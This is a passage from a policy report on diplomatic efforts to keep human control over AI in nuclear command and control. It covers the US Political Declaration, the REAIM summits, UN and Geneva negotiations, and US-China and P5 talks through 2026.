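| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | No | 57 | China, France, UK, US |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | No | 58 by November 2024 | France, UK, US |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | More than 60 | France, UK, US |
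| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | 45 | France, UK |

### The clause that the United States dropped

The State Department released its first Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on February 16, 2023. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists its twelve measures. One asked states to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made the same pledge in 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated the clause as a central proposal of the declaration.

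No other government publicly endorsed that version. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the United States opened for endorsement in November 2023 has ten measures and does not mention nuclear weapons. Negotiators had removed the nuclear clause and moved a promise of further discussions to a list of commitments at the end. They also edited the measure on the care personnel should take, cutting "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase is the standard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

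The official reason for dropping the nuclear clause, according to Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) in *Advancing governance at the nexus of artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons*, was that consultations with allies had shown that the subject needed "much more discussion". Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes the decision to many signatories' belief that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimize them. The two explanations are compatible, since the allies may have wanted to discuss legitimacy. Depp does not name the governments concerned, but some supporters of the UN resolution on nuclear command raised the same worry two years later.

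Dropping the clause made the declaration easier to sign. Thirty-two states had endorsed the new version by the time Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on November 1, and 26 more followed within about a year. China did not endorse it, the South China Morning Post reported, and neither did Russia or North Korea. India, Israel and Pakistan had not signed by March 2024, according to Depp. The only nuclear-armed endorsers were the three governments that had already made the 2022 pledge, so the clause would not have committed any other nuclear-armed state. Its main value would have been to show that dozens of other countries expected human control.

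The declaration's remaining measures still apply to nuclear command, because it covers all "military AI capabilities" with no nuclear exception. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the term includes decision-support systems and software that merges intelligence data. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. An endorsing state that used a model to assess missile warnings should therefore test it rigorously, have senior officials oversee its development, and train its users to resist automation bias. The state should also have safeguards, such as a way to switch the model off if it behaves in unintended ways. These measures are more practical than the clause that negotiators removed, which did not explain how a government should keep people in control.

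Other governments would have trouble checking whether a state had taken any of these steps. Endorsers promise to make their systems transparent and auditable only to their own defense personnel, and Steene and Jenks stress that the measure does not require a state to open its systems to outsiders. Endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the declaration, but each government decides what is appropriate. The declaration has no legal force. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), in the American Journal of International Law, quotes a campaigner for a treaty on autonomous weapons who called the February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

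### The REAIM summits

The State Department had unveiled the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organized in The Hague. The summit produced its own, vaguer Call to Action. China endorsed it, but Russia was not invited, and India and Israel did not sign. Su and colleagues do not include the call among the few official texts they identify as directly addressing AI in nuclear forces.

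The sentence on human control of nuclear weapons reappeared at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. Lee reports in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* that ninety-six nations sent government representatives. The sentence is in paragraph 5 of the Blueprint for Action, reproduced in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), after a passage on keeping AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. It calls human control "especially crucial" and otherwise repeats the American clause almost word for word.

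The Blueprint drops the words "States should", so its nuclear sentence no longer assigns the duty to anyone. It also adds the phrase "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This addition addresses the objection that Depp describes, which makes his account of the 2023 deletion more convincing. The objection could be overcome, since about as many states endorsed the Blueprint with the nuclear sentence as endorsed the declaration without it.

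Pakistan's endorsement of the Blueprint was the main gain. Pakistan had not joined the 2022 pledge, and its endorsement meant accepting, at least politically, that human control should extend to "informing" a nuclear decision. India, Israel, North Korea and Russia did not endorse the Blueprint.

China attended but did not sign. The headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) exaggerates what China rejected, because the Blueprint is a nonbinding, 20-paragraph document that bans nothing. Two months later Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons", so China evidently accepted the principle. It may have objected to the broader phrase "informing and executing", or to something unrelated to nuclear weapons.

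The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its outcome document, REAIM (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons in its 28 paragraphs. It does call for steps to put the Blueprint's principles into practice, so a diplomat could argue that the Seoul sentence still stands. Some of its recommendations would also suit nuclear command, including that AI used in decision-making should "support, not replace" human judgment and that governments should consider crisis-communication arrangements to prevent unintended escalation. REAIM (2026) also warns that artificial superintelligence might outpace the methods used to check that military AI is safe.

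The negotiators did not publish a reason for leaving out the nuclear sentence, but the UN vote two months earlier may explain why they did. France and the United Kingdom had voted against General Assembly resolution 80/23, on nuclear command, while Austria, Malta and Ireland had sponsored it. All five endorsed the A Coruña document, and they probably found it easier to agree on a text that avoided the subject. The negotiators also left out any reference to resolution 80/23, though they cited the General Assembly's two resolutions on military AI in general.

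Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the document on the day, according to The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. The list of endorsing countries in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, later grew to 45. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom were the only nuclear-armed states on it. China and the United States declined to endorse the document. According to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements.

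The American refusal shows that the United States had lost interest in leading this kind of diplomacy, which it had done much to start. The refusal is weak evidence of the US position on human control of nuclear weapons, because the document did not cover that subject and the Trump administration had repeated the 2022 pledge at the UN a few months earlier.

### The General Assembly and the US objection

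The United States also changed its position in the General Assembly. In December 2024 it voted for resolution 79/239, the Assembly's first on AI in the military domain. In 2025 it voted against a follow-up led by the Netherlands and South Korea, the hosts of the first two REAIM summits. The First Committee approved the follow-up by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025); Klare gives 166 votes in favor. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it.

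The Assembly's resolution urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI, authorized a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views, and asked the UN's disarmament office to summarize the discussion. It gave the UN no control over any state's technology. The US delegation argued that the resolution risked starting down a path toward "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", which is a poor description of these measures.

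The prediction that nonbinding texts will lead to binding ones has some support. Many governments want that outcome, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also began with informal meetings. But the same prediction applied to the 2024 resolution, which the United States supported, so the change of administration explains the later US vote better than the wording does. Because the objection is to global rule-making, a government could hold it and still consistently negotiate limits on nuclear command with one or two rivals.

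### Whether the Geneva talks could cover a nuclear launch system

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties began informal discussions of autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2016. For years the group could not agree even on a definition of LAWS.

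By the end of 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had a draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). It defines such a system as a combination of at least one weapon and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. That wording does not exclude nuclear weapons, but the definition opens with the phrase "Within the scope of the application of the CCW" in square brackets, which negotiators normally use for wording still in dispute. The title of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) limits it to conventional weapons, a term that governments ordinarily use to exclude nuclear, chemical and biological ones. If the phrase stays, the definition would almost certainly not cover a nuclear launch system.

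Deleting the phrase from the definition might not change the result, because a nuclear-armed state could still argue that the whole project concerned conventional weapons. The experts' mandate, reproduced in a United Nations (2025) report, was to work "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention".

The definition remained sensitive in 2026. In a working paper on the July draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross called it the foundation for all the later provisions and urged governments not to narrow it (ICRC, 2026). The definition was in paragraph 25 by then, and at a later session Turkey's delegate opened a speech by promising not to talk about that paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript.

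Even if governments agreed to include nuclear weapons, the definition would still have much the same gaps as the US bills. It would not cover software for warning and advice, which is not a weapon. It also might not cover a machine that fired at targets officers had chosen years earlier, because the machine would not "select" them.

If the rules covered only conventional weapons, they might also forbid a missile that can carry either kind of warhead from choosing its own target when it carried a conventional warhead, but not when it carried a nuclear one.

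The talks matter more for weapons outside nuclear command. Su and colleagues warn that AI could help conventional missiles find and destroy mobile nuclear launchers, which might push a government to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. The Geneva rules could cover such a missile if it picked its own targets. However, a rule requiring human control would still let an officer target a nuclear launcher, which would pose much the same danger to the other side.

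### What the November 2026 decision changes

The experts finished their work on September 4, 2026, when they adopted a final report by consensus, according to their chair's remarks in a UN transcript. The parties then had to decide what to do with it. The UN General Assembly had voted 164 to 6 for a resolution calling for the group to complete its elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations.

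After a week of autonomous-weapons talks that ended early on November 21, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but Israel, Russia and the United States opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether the accord will be binding (Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)). The experts, who previously had to formulate elements that an instrument might contain, now have to develop the rules by the 2028 deadline, still without a commitment to a treaty.

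The decision changes very little for nuclear launch systems. The work stays under a convention on conventional weapons, and any party can block the result. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea is a party, so extending the rules to nuclear weapons would require the consent of eight of the nine states that have them.

The new talks could still help indirectly by defining "human control". Russia opposed the UN resolution on nuclear command partly because governments had not agreed on what the term means. A definition agreed in Geneva would make that objection harder to repeat, and diplomats could reuse the definition in a nuclear text. But advocacy groups accuse Russia of doing the most to delay the Geneva talks, and it has no obvious reason to help define the term.

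Supporters of a treaty could also move the talks out of Geneva, either to a separate conference, like those that negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, or to the General Assembly, the venue for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In either setting, they could cover nuclear launch systems and adopt a text over the objections of the nuclear-armed states. Those states could then refuse to join it, as all nine have done with the 2017 treaty.

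## Talks among the nuclear-armed states

A limit negotiated by the nuclear-armed states would at least have the consent of the governments it restricts. These states have two main channels for talks. One is the P5 process, regular meetings among China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have not yet produced a joint position on AI. The other is direct contact between China and the United States, whose presidents affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. US officials described a broader understanding on military AI after a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, but neither government has published it.

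### How the P5 process works

Britain started the process in 2009 by inviting officials from the other four governments to London to discuss confidence-building measures. The five take turns coordinating it, usually for about a year each. China took over from Russia in August 2024. The coordinator hosts meetings, proposes topics and negotiates any joint text. The process has no charter or permanent staff. Officials meet in private, publish no minutes and decide by consensus, so any government can keep a subject out of a joint statement without publicly explaining why.

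The NPT determines the group's membership and timetable. Article VI obliges all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament, and the parties normally meet every five years to review progress. The five nuclear-weapon states prepare for these conferences together, knowing that the other parties will ask what they have achieved. This pressure encourages them to bring something to each conference, but it also gives them a common interest in limiting the demands on them.

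Their joint work has sometimes produced results, such as a 2015 glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms that a Chinese-led working group took about three years to compile. In January 2022 the leaders of the five states affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and since then the five have met mostly at the level of officials and experts.

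The glossary is the more useful precedent for AI. A new edition could define "artificial intelligence" and "human control", which would answer one of Russia's objections to the UN resolution. But Russia would have to approve the definitions, and the five states took much longer to agree on their first list of terms than suppliers now take to replace an AI model.

### The 2022 pledge and the appeal to China and Russia

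France, the United Kingdom and the United States acted outside the P5 process when they made the best-known commitment on AI by P5 members. In July 2022, days before that year's NPT conference, they submitted a paper on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states, in which they pledged human control over "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They also condemned nuclear threats made for coercion and blackmail, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia was therefore unlikely to sign the paper, even if it had little objection to the pledge on human control.

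In May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, especially in the P5. China partly did so six months later, in a joint statement with the United States that covers the final decision to use nuclear weapons but not the work of "informing" it. Russia has not made a matching pledge.

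### AI at the 2026 NPT Review Conference

The NPT conference that opened in New York in April 2026 gave the five an obvious opportunity to adopt shared wording. It started without an agreed basis for negotiation because the last preparatory meeting, in 2025, had ended without recommendations (Reaching Critical Will, *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote a draft outcome document and revised it four times.

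The first draft mentioned maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It also called for measures to reduce risks from emerging technologies, including interference with command and control and the "entanglement" of conventional and nuclear forces that depend on the same systems. The fourth revision omitted both passages. In their place, the president had expanded the text on crisis communications, contacts between militaries and discussion of the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had complained six months earlier that the UN resolution neglected the benefits.

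Accounts differ on who was responsible for the deletion. InDepthNews reported that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes a joint effort in which the five nuclear-weapon states methodically removed specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. Both accounts could be true, since the five may have cooperated on disarmament language while only Russia objected to the AI passage.

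If InDepthNews is right, the United States, Britain and France accepted a sentence on human control in an NPT document soon after voting against resolution 80/23. That would support the view that they already accept the principle and objected at the UN to the General Assembly's continuing involvement. But the claim rests on one outlet, and in a negotiation by consensus, a government that opposes a text can stay silent once another has objected.

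The conference ended on May 22, the third in a row to end without an agreement. The United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward. AI had little to do with the failure. The US delegate said his government had been prepared to accept the fourth revision, which shows that it would have required little on AI.

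Because of the failure, supporters of limits lost a useful procedure. Under the final draft, the next conference would have held structured, in-person discussions of the reports that nuclear-weapon states submit on their policies, according to Flatoff and Kimball. Other governments could have used those discussions to ask each of the five states what it allows AI to do in its command network. The next preparatory meeting is in 2028 and the next conference is in 2031.

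The conference also exposed a dispute about which states should talk to each other at all. The day before it ended, France, the United Kingdom and the United States urged all five to join multilateral talks on strategic stability. China's disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, had already dismissed the American proposal for such talks as an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal. "China has no interest in them," he said. (Most independent estimates give Russia a slightly larger total stockpile.)

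China does not want to discuss its arsenal until Russia and the United States have reduced theirs, because it has far fewer warheads than either. This reason is much weaker for AI, since a rule that a person must order every launch would apply equally to a country with 600 warheads and one with 5,000. China seems to accept the distinction between AI and arsenal size, because it agreed with the United States on a sentence about human control while refusing to negotiate about its arsenal.

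### From Geneva to Lima

China and the United States agreed to hold government talks on AI when Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. Press reports had predicted that the two leaders would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, but they did not announce such a pledge. The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about US restrictions on technology exports. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet in that format again before Biden left office.

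Two months after Geneva, China suspended separate talks on arms control in protest at US weapons sales to Taiwan. Contact on AI continued by other routes, including meetings between senior officials and unofficial talks among experts. On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

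Both governments included the sentence on nuclear weapons in their published accounts of the meeting, which makes the Lima statement the strongest commitment so far between two nuclear rivals on this subject. China had not endorsed the 2022 pledge or, two months before Lima, the Seoul Blueprint. But the sentence came with no definitions and no plan for further meetings, and Biden had two months left in office. Because the commitment was only political, his successor could repeat, reinterpret or ignore it.

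### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025 and in Beijing in May 2026. After the Beijing summit, both governments began describing their relationship as one of "constructive strategic stability". In nuclear policy, strategic stability usually means that neither side has an incentive to strike first. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* explains that the Chinese phrase covers politics and economics as much as the military balance, so a commitment to it implies little about nuclear command.

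The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on the subject during the eighth round of their trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls the dialogue the first and does not mention the earlier talks in Geneva. Xi then visited Washington and told Trump at the White House that, as the two largest AI powers, their countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026).

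After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Its fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said Xi had agreed to the new term.

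The channel could be useful if an AI system escaped its developers' control or attacked another country's networks. Its relevance to nuclear weapons is less clear. The White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In earlier talks, the United States had proposed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. An AI warning system that mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack would seem to qualify, but a government might not want to tell its rival that the system had failed.

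Another obstacle is that the officials leading the talks do not run nuclear forces. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led for the United States, and on the Chinese side the talks began as part of the trade consultations. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. That separate track would be a better place to discuss a false alarm.

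Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. Bessent was more ambitious in a speech on November 10, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons in the reported parts of the speech.

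### What Trump, Bessent and China said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, at an Asia-Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen. Public accounts of what they agreed about AI differ considerably.

| Account | Content on AI | Mentions military use | Mentions nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's official account, published by Xinhua, November 19 | Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI always under human control | No | No |
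| Trump at a White House news conference, November 20 | He and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together | Not in the reported remark | Not in the reported remark |
| Bessent on CNBC, November 20 | Humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | Yes | No |

*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account, attributes the sentence on human control to Xi alone and does not list it among the points both leaders agreed. The main joint result it reports is an action plan for the "constructive strategic stability" relationship. The account also weakens the claim that the two sides share a vocabulary, because Xi still speaks of "artificial intelligence", while "super intelligence" appears only in the passage on Trump's remarks, as one of several areas for cooperation.

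Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported Trump's comment in a Chinese-language article, *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). The comment implies future work on rules but gives no details of what they would cover. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) gave a quite different summary of the two leaders' positions on the day of their meeting. The two reports are compatible if Trump objects to worldwide rules but would accept a few with China.

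Bessent gave the most specific account. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He added that competition with China would not affect the agreement. His phrase "when it says that both sides agree" might refer to an unpublished text, but it could easily be loose wording in a live interview.

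Yang and Wang's account does not mention the agreement Bessent described. The omission is significant because China published the sentence on nuclear weapons from the Lima meeting in 2024, and it could also have published a broader rule for all major military operations if Xi had accepted one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

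The American and Chinese accounts also differed after the Beijing summit in May. The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither point, according to Arms Control Today. The safest conclusion about Shenzhen is that Xi repeated the general principle he had stated in Washington and Bessent gave it a military meaning, perhaps based on what he heard in the room.

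Even if Xi accepted Bessent's version in full, it would be weaker than the Lima sentence in one respect, because a human can be "involved" in a decision by approving whatever appears on a screen, while "control" suggests the power to refuse or change it. The Shenzhen version would also be broader, because it covers conventional operations. These include attacks on the other side's nuclear forces or warning satellites, which could start a nuclear war before anyone had decided to use a nuclear weapon.

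### Russia and the United States after New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026. It had limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections, data exchanges and a commission to discuss compliance. It did not regulate command systems or software. According to a working paper for the NPT conference on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the treaty's expiry left the nuclear-weapon states with no legally binding, verifiable agreement on the size or deployment of their arsenals.

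The loss of contact between specialists affects AI more directly. For most of the time the treaty was in force, American and Russian officers regularly inspected each other's bases, and diplomats in the commission could ask about anything that looked wrong. That contact had largely ended before the treaty did, since inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. These officers and diplomats would have been well placed to discuss how each side keeps humans in charge of a launch.

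Neither Russia nor the United States has announced any talks on AI in nuclear command since New START expired. Russia offered to keep observing the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump responded that experts should work on a new and better treaty. At the NPT conference, Russia and China were still urging the United States to accept the offer, while the American delegation called for talks that included China. The American and Russian militaries agreed in February to reopen a high-level dialogue that had lapsed in 2021, and emergency links from the Cold War remain available.

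In November 2026 China's Foreign Ministry said it was in contact with Russia and the United States about a possible three-way summit, according to a headline linked from Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A sentence on human control would be one of the easier things for such a summit to adopt, because China and the United States have already agreed on one and only Russia would be making a new commitment. Russia might want something in return, such as limits on missile defense, since it told the UN that AI should not be separated from the wider strategic balance.

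### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

The other four nuclear-armed states are not part of the P5 process. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Admitting them to the P5 would look like recognizing their nuclear status, which many NPT parties oppose. China has also been reluctant to discuss nuclear matters with India for that reason. A P5 statement on AI would therefore not cover the region where missiles have the shortest flight times.

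In the Lahore memorandum of 1999, India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could create a risk of nuclear war. A serious fault in an AI command system might qualify. But in March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge it publicly. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it at once. Both governments have said that people should decide on nuclear use, so a joint statement to that effect would require little new policy from either, though the conflict of May 2025 has made such a statement politically harder.

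Israel has long refused to confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily promise to keep humans in control of a nuclear command system. It could instead make a general promise about all strategic or long-range weapons, which would cover nuclear missiles without naming them.

North Korea's position is the most worrying on paper. Its nuclear law of September 2022 requires a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" could mean that a machine would decide, but it may only describe standing orders to officers, and the same law gives the country's leader sole command of nuclear forces. Outsiders do not know which meaning North Korea intends. Clarification would be valuable even without a wider agreement, because an adversary that believed the response was automatic might avoid striking the leadership, or might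 try to destroy all the launchers first.

### China's proposal on no first use

China has promised since 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. In July 2024 it submitted a paper to an NPT meeting proposing that the five nuclear-weapon states negotiate a treaty on mutual no first use or issue a joint statement. Chinese officials often present this as the most important way to reduce nuclear risk, and it competes for attention with narrower proposals such as a rule on AI.

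The United States has rejected a no-first-use policy for itself. The Biden administration considered one in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and concluded that it would create unacceptable risk, mainly because allies might face large conventional attacks. American officials have also asked how China's no-first-use pledge fits with the rapid growth of its arsenal. Russia dropped the general Soviet pledge in 1993, but agreed with China in 1994 that neither would use nuclear weapons first against the other. Its November 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity. No first use was among the subjects that the president of the 2026 NPT conference removed or weakened in the draft.

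China has not publicly made no first use a condition for a commitment on AI. It accepted the Lima sentence even though the United States kept its policy of not ruling out first use, which is good evidence that the two subjects can be negotiated separately.

A country that pledges no first use and waits for nuclear explosions on its territory before responding has less need for software that interprets warnings in minutes. But the Pentagon believes that China is developing the ability to launch after it detects incoming missiles and before they land. A leader who launched on such a warning could intend only to retaliate but, because of a false alarm, use nuclear weapons first. A no-first-use pledge would therefore not remove the danger of bad warning software, especially if each side relied on its pledge and paid less attention to its sensors.

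### From parallel statements to an agreement

In Lima, China and the United States published the same sentence, and each remained free to interpret it. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin had done something similar in June 1998, when they announced that their countries would not target nuclear weapons at each other. The announcement improved the political mood, but either side could have restored the targets within minutes without the other knowing.

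The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a better model. The two navies had been harassing each other for years, and several ships had collided. The agreement defined the ships and aircraft it covered and barred captains from particular acts, such as simulating attacks by aiming guns at a passing ship. It renewed automatically every three years unless one side gave notice. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement had no inspections and did not need the Senate's approval, yet both navies found it useful enough to keep.

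Negotiators could reach an agreement on AI without fully defining the technology. They could define "human control" as an identified person's power to refuse, change or stop a launch, and apply that rule to every order, whatever software was involved. They would still have to agree on translations, because two governments can easily think they mean the same thing by a term when they don't, as happened with "super intelligence". That term also wouldn't ordinarily cover a missile-warning model.

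The states in these talks would then have to specify which AI functions to restrict. The easiest list would prohibit any machine from creating or altering an order to use a nuclear weapon, or from transferring the authority to give one. All three potential participants could accept this while keeping AI in warning and planning, although Russia would have to consider its Perimeter system, which reportedly passes launch authority to a surviving crew. A more ambitious list would also require officers to see independent sensor data before they acted on a model's warning. This would cover the stage where AI could do most to cause a mistaken launch, but governments would resist it more because it involves secret systems.

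Neither the Lima sentence nor the Shenzhen understanding has a fixed term, so it is unclear whether a new president inherits them or when the parties should review them. An agreement with a three-year term and automatic renewal would survive a change of leader unless the successor ended it. The renewal date would also give officials a reason to ask whether newer software had made the list of functions obsolete.

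Each side would also need a way to raise doubts with the other. Suppose Chinese officers read the American commander's statement that AI is "integral" to Strategic Command's mission and wonder whether AI can affect a launch order. They could ask at an annual meeting, and the Americans could answer that it analyzes data and has no connection to the system that transmits orders. The answer might be false or incomplete, and a government could use its questions to collect intelligence. But the Chinese could also learn something from a refusal to answer, and a false answer would do political damage if a leak or defector exposed it. Military officers would have to attend, since neither the US Treasury nor China's Commerce Ministry controls how launch orders are transmitted.

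## Proposals for a moratorium or a treaty

Campaigners and researchers want the nuclear-armed states to go beyond parallel statements and agree on a joint declaration, a temporary halt or a treaty. The least demanding proposals would ban only AI systems that could launch nuclear weapons on their own, which governments say they do not want. Proposals that also cover AI used for warning and advice would do more to prevent a mistaken launch, but governments would have to give up tools they are already buying.

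### The Castel Gandolfo assembly

At the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War on July 14, 2026, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association asked the nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, "either through coordinated action or in a binding agreement". He said that the "human in the loop" principle was necessary but could not prevent every kind of accident, and that national policies were too easy to change. Two months later, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wrote that a binding agreement would be ideal. He did not propose a moratorium on AI in either text.

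Kimball's examples went further than his general request. Command systems would have automatic "firebreaks" to block any step toward nuclear use that no human had approved. AI that assists early warning would stay physically disconnected from launch authority. Officers would not use AI to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to find new targets once a nuclear war had begun. The targeting rule, like Gillibrand's proposed ban, would affect the daily work of US Strategic Command. The disconnection rule would be easier to accept, but it would protect only the equipment that sends orders. A false alarm could still reach the president, who also has launch authority, through a briefing.

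The assembly had more than 200 participants, including laureates, religious leaders, nuclear experts and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes it as an outgrowth of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. On July 16 the participants issued the Rome Declaration, which more than a dozen laureates signed (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026, *AI for peace*).

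*Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the declaration of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, calls for a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It does not specify who should negotiate the treaty, who should join first or which functions it should cover. No government considers its own integration reckless, so negotiators would have to list the forbidden practices, such as relying on a warning model that nobody has tested on independent data. The vague wording probably made the text easier for the participants to support, since they included both disarmament campaigners and AI company staff.

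The participants made many requests besides the treaty, including a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development and the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period. One organizer, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, put abolition first in the headline of its announcement, *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Nuclear-armed governments are therefore likely to see the treaty as part of a campaign against their arsenals, even if they could accept a rule on AI by itself.

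### Other appeals

A year earlier, 13 Nobel laureates and 40 nuclear experts had issued a declaration in Chicago, according to UChicago News. *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) asked nuclear-armed states to strengthen human control, give leaders more time to decide and adopt a "two-person rule", under which at least two people would take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule would change American practice much more than a ban on machine launch decisions would, because the president now decides alone. The declaration did not propose a treaty or a moratorium on AI.

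The broadest proposal came from a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) urged the government to lead international efforts to prohibit the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Taken literally, this would ban AI from routing messages as well as from deciding to launch. The government did not take up the proposal. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) promised to maintain human political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and said the government was encouraging other nuclear states to do the same.

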